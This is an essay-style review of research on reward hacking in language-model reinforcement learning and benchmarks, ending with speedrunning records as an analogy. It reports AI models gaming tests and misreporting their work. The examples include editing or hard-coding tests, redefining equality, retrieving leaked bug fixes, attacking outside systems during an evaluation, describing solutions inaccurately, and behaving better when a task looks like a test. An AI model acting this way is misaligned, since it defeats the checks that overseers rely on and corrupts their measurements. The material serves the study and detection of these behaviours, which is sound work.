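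| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
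| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column mostly reflects chance, since two sets of five runs with identical settings had median onsets that differed by 23.5% on average. SimHack did better partly because 100 simulations average out more randomness than five runs do. It also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

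The zeros in the first row make both methods look more accurate than they are. If a run never reaches 50% hacking, Deng and colleagues count its last step as the onset, so the zeros probably mean that hacking rarely reached that level at the lower learning rate. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A developer who plans to stop training before hacking takes over needs to know how early it might start, as well as when it typically does. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, and scored late predictions four times as harshly as early ones. SimHack's predictions were barely better than those from five real runs (0.079 against 0.083, where lower is better), and with 32 attempts per problem they were much worse.

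### What carried over from the small model

SimHack needs more than the rate of hacking before training. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate could take substantially longer to reach onset. Prime Intellect's result for common words is consistent with this, because those runs kept the model and the task fixed. Changing the training recipe can matter as much as changing the starting rate. Onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, and also when the easiest problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that the order matters because it leaves hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks.

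They also used the simulator to choose problem orders that would delay hacking. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four orders they selected than with four standard orders. But they had designed the candidates by hand to delay hacking, and they didn't train with any of the rejected ones, so it is unclear how much the simulator contributed.

The ten small runs used for the forecasts took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. But measuring the larger model's initial rates took 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, or about a million in total, while a typical training run of that model used only about 50,000. Deng and colleagues had therefore sampled the larger model's starting behavior far more heavily than training would. They used the small model only to predict how hacking spreads once it exists.

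That is a success, but a narrow one. Deng and colleagues built the loopholes themselves and had a detector for each. The small and large models came from one family, differed about sevenfold in size, and trained on the same pool of problems. The fitted effects are specific to those problems, and the simulation would have no separate category for a new kind of exploit.

### Probing a model before it hacks

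A wider gap in model size can include a threshold above which hacking becomes much more common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests, which the models could fool in three known ways. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked in 8% of attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model in 48% and the 14-billion-parameter model in 65%. Ten reference runs at the smallest size would have produced few hacks from which to learn how hacking spreads.

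The researchers therefore looked for a warning sign during training. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but didn't solve the problem. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited test, and how it could pass while being wrong. Two other language models graded the replies. The warning score was the share of solutions for which the model gave clear answers to all three questions.

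In the 14-billion-parameter model, this score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began about 40 steps later, at about step 164. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the results and didn't fix it in advance, but they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

The score also provided information beyond the hacking rate. Some checkpoints hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but had high scores, and 20 steps later their average rate was 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores reached only 25%. A developer who extrapolated from the hacking rate alone would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

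In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had already learned to hack and trained it with an accurate reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A forecast based on when a fresh model starts hacking would therefore be far too late for a model with this history, even if both rarely hacked at the start.

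The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which rarely hacked, had a final score of 0.10, against 0.62 and 0.78 for the larger two. This gives some support for using the score as a warning. But the same score doesn't imply the same hacking rate in different models. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.82, and hacked in 48% of attempts. The probe also requires showing the model examples of the hack, so someone has to know the hack already.

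### Why some exploits start late

In many RL runs, the scorer is another language model that grades answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such a scorer one known bias at a time, a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks with four biases each. Hacking started in six of the eight cases, between steps 68 and 478.

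The timing depended on whether the rewarded feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is less common.

| Task | Feature the judge favored | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
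| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A likely reason is that training on the real task also reinforces whatever appears in good answers. Evidence from six cases is suggestive at best, and the developer would have to know the bias to calculate the ratio. The table also leaves out the two cases in which hacking never started. Wang and colleagues suspect that those features were too rare for the model to find in the available steps, but confirming this would require longer runs.

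Once hacking had started, the feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The exception was the required format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. This hardly changed when the bonus was varied between 0.3 and 1.0. The model seems to have had trouble producing the format. When asked for it directly, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger reward didn't make up for this lack of skill, so a more capable model might well adopt the same exploit faster.

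### Models that never start

A near-zero hacking rate at the start of training doesn't distinguish a model that will learn to hack from one that won't. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them rewrite both. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats. All the models still hacked at a rate near zero when RL began. Within 100 steps, most were cheating at least some of the time, and two later reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, although it had seen the same examples. In a separate experiment with smaller models and 2,000 examples,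 a higher share of cheats led to earlier hacking.

The training history also affected which exploit a model used. A model that had learned to cheat through RL alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, while a model that had seen o4-mini's cheats rewrote the test so that it always passed. A developer who knew when the first model started to hack would not have known from that what to look for in the second.

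EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trouble getting models to hack. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of planted exploit, along with hints that made it possible to work out the exploits. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

Lack of ability seems to be only part of the explanation. After fine-tuning on half the exploit types, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the others when asked to. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of them, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A forecast based on what each model could do when asked would have been the same for both.

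In follow-up work, EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of an exploit while it was still too rare to measure easily. The group used importance sampling, starting GPT-OSS off with reasoning written by a copy of the model trained to exploit. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was three in a billion, but the true rate was about three in 10,000. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, and estimates from the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on ordinary or unrelated data. The group used fine-tuning throughout, so the method is untested in RL.

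One reason for the low estimates is that early exploits often looked accidental. Of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, 62.5% came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at a later checkpoint. The 14-billion-parameter model in the probing study changed similarly. It defended 82% of the hacked solutions as correct at step 40, but only 14% by step 200. A monitor that searches for stated intentions to cheat could therefore miss the period when a forecast would be most valuable.

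### New exploits late in a production run

Developers of commercial models don't plant exploits in their training environments. Many train coding agents on real bugs from public software projects, and the copy of the project sometimes still contains the later change that fixed the bug, which the agent can look up. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracks this exploit during RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by counting commands that reveal a project's later history. This method works for exploits that developers have already identified.

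Before training a coding agent, the Qwen team closed that route by removing the links, branches and tags through which the agent could find the fix (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). In later stages of RL, the agent found new ways to get it, such as reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading a fresh copy. The team couldn't turn off network access because the agent needed it to install software. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a download tool, and a manual check found that this effectively ended the hacking.

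The report says this behavior grew as the model became more capable. But capability and the number of attempts both increase during a single RL run, so the curves can't show which caused the growth. With the blocker in place, the average length of an attempt still rose from 50 to 130 turns, and longer attempts give an agent more chances to try things.

To predict when the Qwen agents would start downloading the fix, SimHack would have needed a detector for those downloads and reference runs that contained them. The probing study would have needed an example of the exploit to show the model. The team had none of these until the agents found the exploit. These methods can forecast the timing of a known exploit, at least over modest changes in scale, but none of the experiments predicted that an unknown one existed.

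Such an exploit can go unnoticed for months. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, and that the company learned of it only when the system crashed. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the same system.

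## Whether more capable language models cheat more

Developers and outside testers also count how often finished models cheat, but comparing these counts across successive releases may not show how cheating changes with capability. Rogero reviewed several of the counts and called the results mixed. They conflict partly because the studies define cheating differently.

### What counts as cheating

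*SpecBench* measures reward hacking by the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Its 30 tasks ask an agent to write a complete program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

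Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the trend comes from weaker models doing worse on the hidden tests. But an honest programmer of modest ability would also do worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. In the most common failure, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers don't regard this failure as deliberate, and they rarely found deliberate exploits. The result is good evidence that stronger models write more complete programs, but weak evidence that they cheat less.

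In an extreme case of these rare exploits, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores in other tasks either, and the largest gaps often grew.

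In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible to pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, told the models to follow the descriptions, and counted every pass as cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest they tested, passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Anthropic's models were the exception, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

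This measure makes weaker models look more honest, because it counts failed attempts to cheat as honest behavior. Suppose two models each try to cheat on 60% of tasks. If the weaker one succeeds in a third of its attempts and the stronger one in nine tenths, their measured cheating rates are 20% and 54%.

An audit by Cursor, a coding-tool company, measured how much models gain on SWE-bench when they can look up the existing fix for a bug, as the Qwen team's agents did. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) compares scores in the standard setup with scores after Cursor removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. The table shows results on the multilingual version of the benchmark, with each model at its highest listed effort setting.

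| Model | Standard score | Sealed score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the sealed score by 6.0, so about three fifths of the apparent progress depended on access that the sealed setup removed. The gap between the two scores did not grow in this way for the GPT models. Some of its growth in the Claude models may reflect a larger search budget. Raising the effort setting of Opus 4.8 from "high" to "max" increased the gap from 3.8 points to 9.1, though the gap was 5.2 points at the "low" setting.

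On another version, SWE-bench Pro, an AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The model scored 87.1%, so those cases made up about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the model could apparently have fixed most of those bugs itself. A difference in scores measures how much a model gains from cheating, so it can greatly understate how often the model cheats.

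### Training can matter more than capability

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-style computing tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one task, the model had to search a large log for certain entries, but a nearby folder contained a file with the precomputed answer.

The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further mainly on example answers, used an exploit in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained with RL directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%. Their task success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%. Thaman notes that all of the post-training differed between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate RL as the cause. But it shows that cheating can rise more than twentyfold with only a small gain in measured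 ability.

The results for the other models support this. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 had nearly the same success rate (88.5% and 87.9%), but Thaman detected no exploits by Opus and measured an exploit rate of 11.8% for o3. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is only about 0.26.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every use of an exploit, so nobody had to interpret the model's behavior. Average hacking rates for 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between the models' hacking rates and their win rates in games without hacking was 0.33, or 0.08 without Gemma, the weakest player.

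How the models ranked by cheating rate also depended on the exploit. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of trials. In two-player games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7%. A developer who had tested only one of these exploits would have learned little about the others.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to varying size alone. The researchers trained four models from one family with the same flawed reward, which scored the form of an answer and favored refusals. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion and 19.1% at 8 billion, then only slightly further, to 18.3% at 32 billion. Even for the largest model, a judge model rated 54.9% of the answers after RL worse than those from before it.

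The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. Under a more extreme reward, the hacking rate with the DAPO algorithm was 67.2% at 2 billion parameters and 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, the rate stayed between 67% and 68%.

This conflicts with the Qwen2.5 coding study, in which hacking became much more common above 1.5 billion parameters. A plausible reason is that the exploits require different amounts of skill. Any model can refuse a question, so a larger model is no better at this exploit and may be better at the real task. Writing a wrong program that still passes the tests takes more skill. Greater capability could make simple exploits rarer and difficult ones more common in the same model.

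### How task difficulty changes the rate

Thaman also made a harder variant of each task, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same exploits. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including the two that had shown none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0% to 1.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0% to 1.2%). The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for those two Claude models are small enough to be chance, but all 13 rates are unlikely to have risen by chance.

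Roth and colleagues found the same pattern for most of the models and games they tested. Hacking increased when they made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi or shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly.

Zhong and colleagues instead found that models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The findings are compatible because none of the altered versions could be solved honestly, so greater difficulty only made cheating harder, since a model has to understand the code before it can fool the tests. In the other two studies, more difficult tasks were harder to solve honestly but no harder to exploit.

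This could make a fixed benchmark misleading about stronger models. Suppose every model cheats on 2% of the tasks it finds easy and 20% of those near the limit of its ability. If half the benchmark is near an old model's limit, that model cheats on 11% of the tasks. If only a tenth of the same benchmark is near a stronger model's limit, the stronger model cheats on 3.8%. But if people then give the stronger model harder work, half of it near its limit, it cheats on 11% of that work.

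The choice of tasks also explains some large differences between published figures. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of attempts across two large task collections. In a METR experiment on the effect of prompts, published the same year, the rate was 80%. In early 2026, Rogero reports, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The increase from 1% or 2% in 2025 to 80% in 2026 mostly reflects a difference in tasks.

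Instructions can change the cheating rate just as much. In one set of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only to 33%. Under the loosest instructions, the two models had cheated at similar rates, both above 85%. In METR's prompt experiment, however, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%.

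When Zhong and colleagues let models on the SWE-bench tasks stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. So a ranking of models by how much they cheat partly depends on how each responds to the particular prompt used.

### Exploits with more steps

It is less disputed that the exploits have become more elaborate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post from spring 2025, contrasts earlier systems, which usually found exploits by accident, with language models that reason about how a scorer works. In one METR test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, it copied the reference model and added a little random noise to make the result look newly trained.

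The post argues that most models from before 2024 lacked the ability to carry out many of these exploits, so each difficult exploit should become more frequent once models are capable of it. It does not address how the frequency changes as models improve beyond that point.

Later cases involve still longer plans. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the encrypted answers online. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside organizations' systems during an evaluation, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

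Models with similar cheating rates can also differ in how they cheat. On one set of impossible tasks, editing the tests accounted for over 79% of the Claude models' cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of cases: editing the tests, recognizing particular test inputs, returning different results when the same function ran again, and redefining "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. Making the test files read-only was therefore particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but it does not prevent the other three methods.

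More elaborate exploits are harder to detect, so the measured rate of cheating can fall even if models cheat just as often. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks involving many files. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the cases, for a measured rate of 18%. If a successor cheats just as often but in ways that the monitor catches only half the time, the measured rate falls to 10%.

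As in EleutherAI's experiments, a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal an exploit. Thaman could read the reasoning of some models, and 72% of those models' exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. The other 28% came with none.

### Lower rates in the newest models

In several tests from late 2026, new models cheated much less than the previous generation. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's released products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely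 to cheat on complex tasks.

In an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified how the evaluation relates to Astra's training and warned that a result of zero observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also asked readers to consider the result together with its findings on whether the model knows when it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. In an environment where Fable did cheat, peralice then added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

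| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 40% less often than its predecessor without the line and 87% less often with it. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depends on how obvious the test is. If Fable 5.2 also recognizes some tests without being told, its ordinary benchmark scores may be too favorable.

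The work took a few days and covered one environment, and the author calls the findings tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well rather than as a sign that the model was being tested. But two other observations suggest that the benchmark average was too favorable. Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed task from a public benchmark, and in some runs it described its solutions inaccurately. Those descriptions at first made the automatic grader's correct cheating flags look like mistakes.

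When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. METR found this partly reassuring because the misbehavior was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported some of it, and a company that catches such behavior would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that outside testers can't determine whether this has happened in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they don't get deep enough access to a company's internal systems.

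### Why successive releases do not form a capability curve

Changes in cheating rates from one model release to the next can reflect training as well as capability, because companies can train new models against the exploits they caught in old ones. Suppose a model uses known exploits on 30% of tasks and unknown exploits, which nobody knows how to detect, on another 2%. Its more capable successor, trained against the known exploits, uses them on 1% of tasks but uses unknown ones on 6%. The total cheating rate falls from 32% to 7% even though the use of unknown exploits triples.

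The tests also change. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history, where agents had been looking for fixes, so a new model can't cheat that way in the current version. Such repairs can have a larger effect than most differences between models. When Thaman protected the files used for scoring, checked each step and limited file access, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the success rate.

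Faulty tasks may also encourage cheating. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If a broken test rejects every correct solution, a model can pass only by cheating, as in ImpossibleBench. Repairing the test would then lower the cheating rate of every model that took it.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest and highest estimates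 differ by a factor of at least 24, so it would be unclear where to place Sol on a plot of cheating against capability.

The problem persists in later models. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 with the copy of the program installed on its machine. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A more perceptive model could therefore cheat more on one benchmark and less on another, depending on what it does when it recognizes a test.

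### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

A cleaner experiment would compare several models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data with the same RL procedure. None would have been trained to avoid the exploits in the test. Researchers would train each size several times to account for chance differences between runs.

The models would then work with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. Researchers would plant exploits that a program can detect, like those of Roth and colleagues, so that a subtle cheat counts as much as a clumsy one. They would record failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, to separate a model's willingness to cheat from its skill at cheating. In a separate experiment, they would raise the number of attempts to show how much of any trend a larger search budget could produce without a better model.

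To account for task difficulty, researchers would need to compare the models twice, once on the same tasks and once on tasks that each model can solve honestly about half the time. If larger models cheat less in the first comparison but not in the second, it is probably just because the shared tasks are easier for them. Researchers would also run every task with and without signs that it is a test.

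Such an experiment would need far more runs than most current benchmarks have. *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents try to make a language model run faster, flagged 11 of 180 runs for breaking rules stated in the prompt. But each of the 15 agents had only 12 runs, and an agent with 12 clean runs could still have a true cheating rate of 22%. Researchers would need about 1,100 runs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a cheating rate of 2% from one of 4%. Thaman reports costs of $5 to $50 per run for leading models, so 1,100 runs would cost about $5,500 to $55,000 for each model, exploit and level of difficulty.

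## Speedrunning as a long record of exploit discovery

Developers change both their AI models and their tests every few months, which makes a new cheating rate hard to interpret. Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and some have spent more than 20 years searching the same unchanged games for exploits. Their dated records show what can happen to a score when people keep optimizing it long after the easy gains are gone.

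A run usually ends when the credits start or when the player loses control for the last time. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) explains that the players of each game negotiate categories with separate rules. The any% category allows any way of reaching the end. Other categories ban a particular trick or require the player to collect every item. Speedrun.com, the most popular site for organizing runs, hosts over 5.4 million of them.

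In any% speedruns, completion time is the proxy, and playing the game as its designers intended is the objective that the proxy stops tracking. Runners don't mind, because they want a low time. But some designers intended players to need a certain number of items to finish, so we can measure how much of the intended game remains in each record run by counting the items collected.

Some of the best-documented histories are of tool-assisted speedruns. Karnofsky's *Tool-assisted speedrunning* describes how people make them. They play in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and advance the game one frame at a time so they can time every button press exactly. The emulator then plays back the recorded inputs, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's reflexes.

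### Super Mario 64

The designers of Super Mario 64 meant players to collect at least 70 stars before the final level. The table shows some tool-assisted times from TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario 64*.

| Published | Stars collected | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | 16 | 16:26.77 | First published run |
| May 2007 | 16 | 15:08.00 | Better routes and precision |
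| August 2007 | 1 | 6:47.27 | A glitch through a locked door |
| November 2007 | 1 | 6:42.65 | Small improvements |
| December 2007 | 0 | 5:47.37 | The last star skipped |
| April 2012 | 0 | 5:02.25 | New tricks and precision |
| November 2016 | 0 | 4:21.30 | One of two keys skipped |
| July 2021 | 0 | 4:18.98 | A new technique |

Runners skip most of the missing stars with a trick called the backwards long jump. According to SDA Knowledge Base's *Super Mario 64*, the programmers set no reasonable cap on Mario's backward speed. A player who repeats the jump in the right place can go fast enough to pass through a closed door. Dot Esports reports that four of these jumps get a human runner past the star doors and up a staircase that never ends for players with fewer than 70 stars.

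The commentary on TASVideos shows that the 2005 run already used the backwards long jump on the staircase. To pass one of the doors, though, it relied on a glitch with a rabbit named MIPS, which required 15 stars. In August 2007, two players used the jump on that door as well, so they no longer needed the 15 stars. This new use of an exploit that had been in the published run for almost 21 months cut the time by more than half.

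The four improvements between November 2005 and May 2007 saved 79 seconds in total, and the next one saved 501. Nobody would have expected such a large gain from extending the earlier trend, but someone who listed the remaining obstacles and the known glitches might at least have considered it. The 2016 improvement could have been considered in the same way, because players had long been looking for a way to skip one of the two keys, though nobody could say when they would find it or whether it existed.

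### Ocarina of Time

The any% record for The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time fell in a similar way. These times are by human players.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 25:32 | Warp from the first dungeon to the final castle |
| Mid-2019 | 16:58 | Years of refinement |
| January 2020 | 13:48, then 12:59 | Jump from the starting village to the credits |
| By February 1, 2020 | Under 10:00 | Refinement of the jump |
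| Later in 2020 | 7:48 | Further refinement |
| February 2024 | 3:51 | Further refinement |

Fandom's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’* describes an earlier large drop. Players spent years saving minutes at a time to get below five hours, until one of them cut more than an hour from the record.

The 2012 discovery is known as wrong warping. After the boss of the first dungeon, a beam of light normally carries the hero, Link, away in a short scene. Another glitch lets Link play almost any item as a musical instrument, and the player can use it to keep control during that scene and leave the room at a precise moment. The game then combines the door's destination with the number of the scene it was about to play, and loads a room in the final castle. This skips the whole part of the game where Link is an adult, as the notes to a 2012 run on TASVideos explain. By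 the time Kotaku's *After 14 Years, Ocarina of Time Can Now be Beaten* reported the 25:32 run, somebody had already finished in under 24 minutes.

Runners then used more or less the same route until the end of 2019, according to TheGamer. The 16:58 record ended a four-year effort to get below 17 minutes. In January 2020, the runner Lozoots beat it by 3 minutes and 10 seconds, then took off another 49 seconds, as Kotaku Australia reported.

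That drop began in October 2019, when a player noticed that changing rooms turned an object held by Link's boomerang into a door. Normally, the game writes a held object's position and rotation to that object's place in memory. In some circumstances, it removes the object but keeps writing to the same place, even after loading something else there. By controlling what the game loads and which way the removed object faces, a player can overwrite parts of the program.

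This makes arbitrary code execution possible, which means the game can be made to run instructions the player supplies. In a tool-assisted run that took 6:37, the instructions are button presses on two controllers, which over six frames make the console start the credits. According to the run's notes on TASVideos, the same player could change what was in a treasure chest two weeks after the first video. The first code execution came two weeks after that, and full control of the game a month later.

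Anyone who followed only the record saw no change for six months and then a sudden drop. The people looking for glitches had about three months of warning, during which the effects became steadily more powerful. This progress did not show in the record because early versions of the exploit saved no time.

### Super Mario World

Super Mario World's jump to the credits works on the same principle. The console keeps a table of the horizontal positions of objects in the level. Players move the objects to exact places and then trigger a glitch that makes the console read the table as program code.

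According to The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*, a player called Jeffw356 first put the trick together in an emulator, finishing in 4:59. In January 2015, SethBling performed it on a real console in 5:59.6 (Hackaday, 2015), then in 4:49 a day later. Kotaku Australia noted at the time that players had once thought the jump nearly impossible for a human. In 2018, SethBling used a new variation with four controllers to finish in under 55 seconds. The previous record was about 1:13 (Game Informer, 2018).

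The tool-assisted records show that the older methods revealed little about jumping to the credits, because refining them would not have led to it. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World* shows that runs using the game's built-in shortcuts improved from 10:52 to 9:54, while runs that jump to the credits improved from 2:36 to 0:42.

But not every heavily searched game has had a comparable sudden drop in its record time. A leading any% run of the original Super Mario Bros. took 5:00 in 2007, and the record on October 31, 2026 was 4:54.299. Players found several glitches in those 19 years, but together they saved only about six seconds. That record is 0.034 seconds slower than the best tool-assisted run under the same rules.

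### What the record statistics predict

Three histories that people retell because they are dramatic can't show how often such drops occur. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla assembled 1,462 runs from 22 categories in 15 games, but left open how to improve on a forecast that records would not change.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, solved this with 1,731 records from 25 categories. They measured each improvement by the logarithm of the old time divided by the new one, which is close to the percentage saved when the saving is small. The typical improvement shrank as a power of the number of records so far, t. With their average coefficients, its median size is

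0.083 · t^(−0.93)

A typical first improvement is therefore about 8%, the tenth is about 1% and the fiftieth is about 0.2%.

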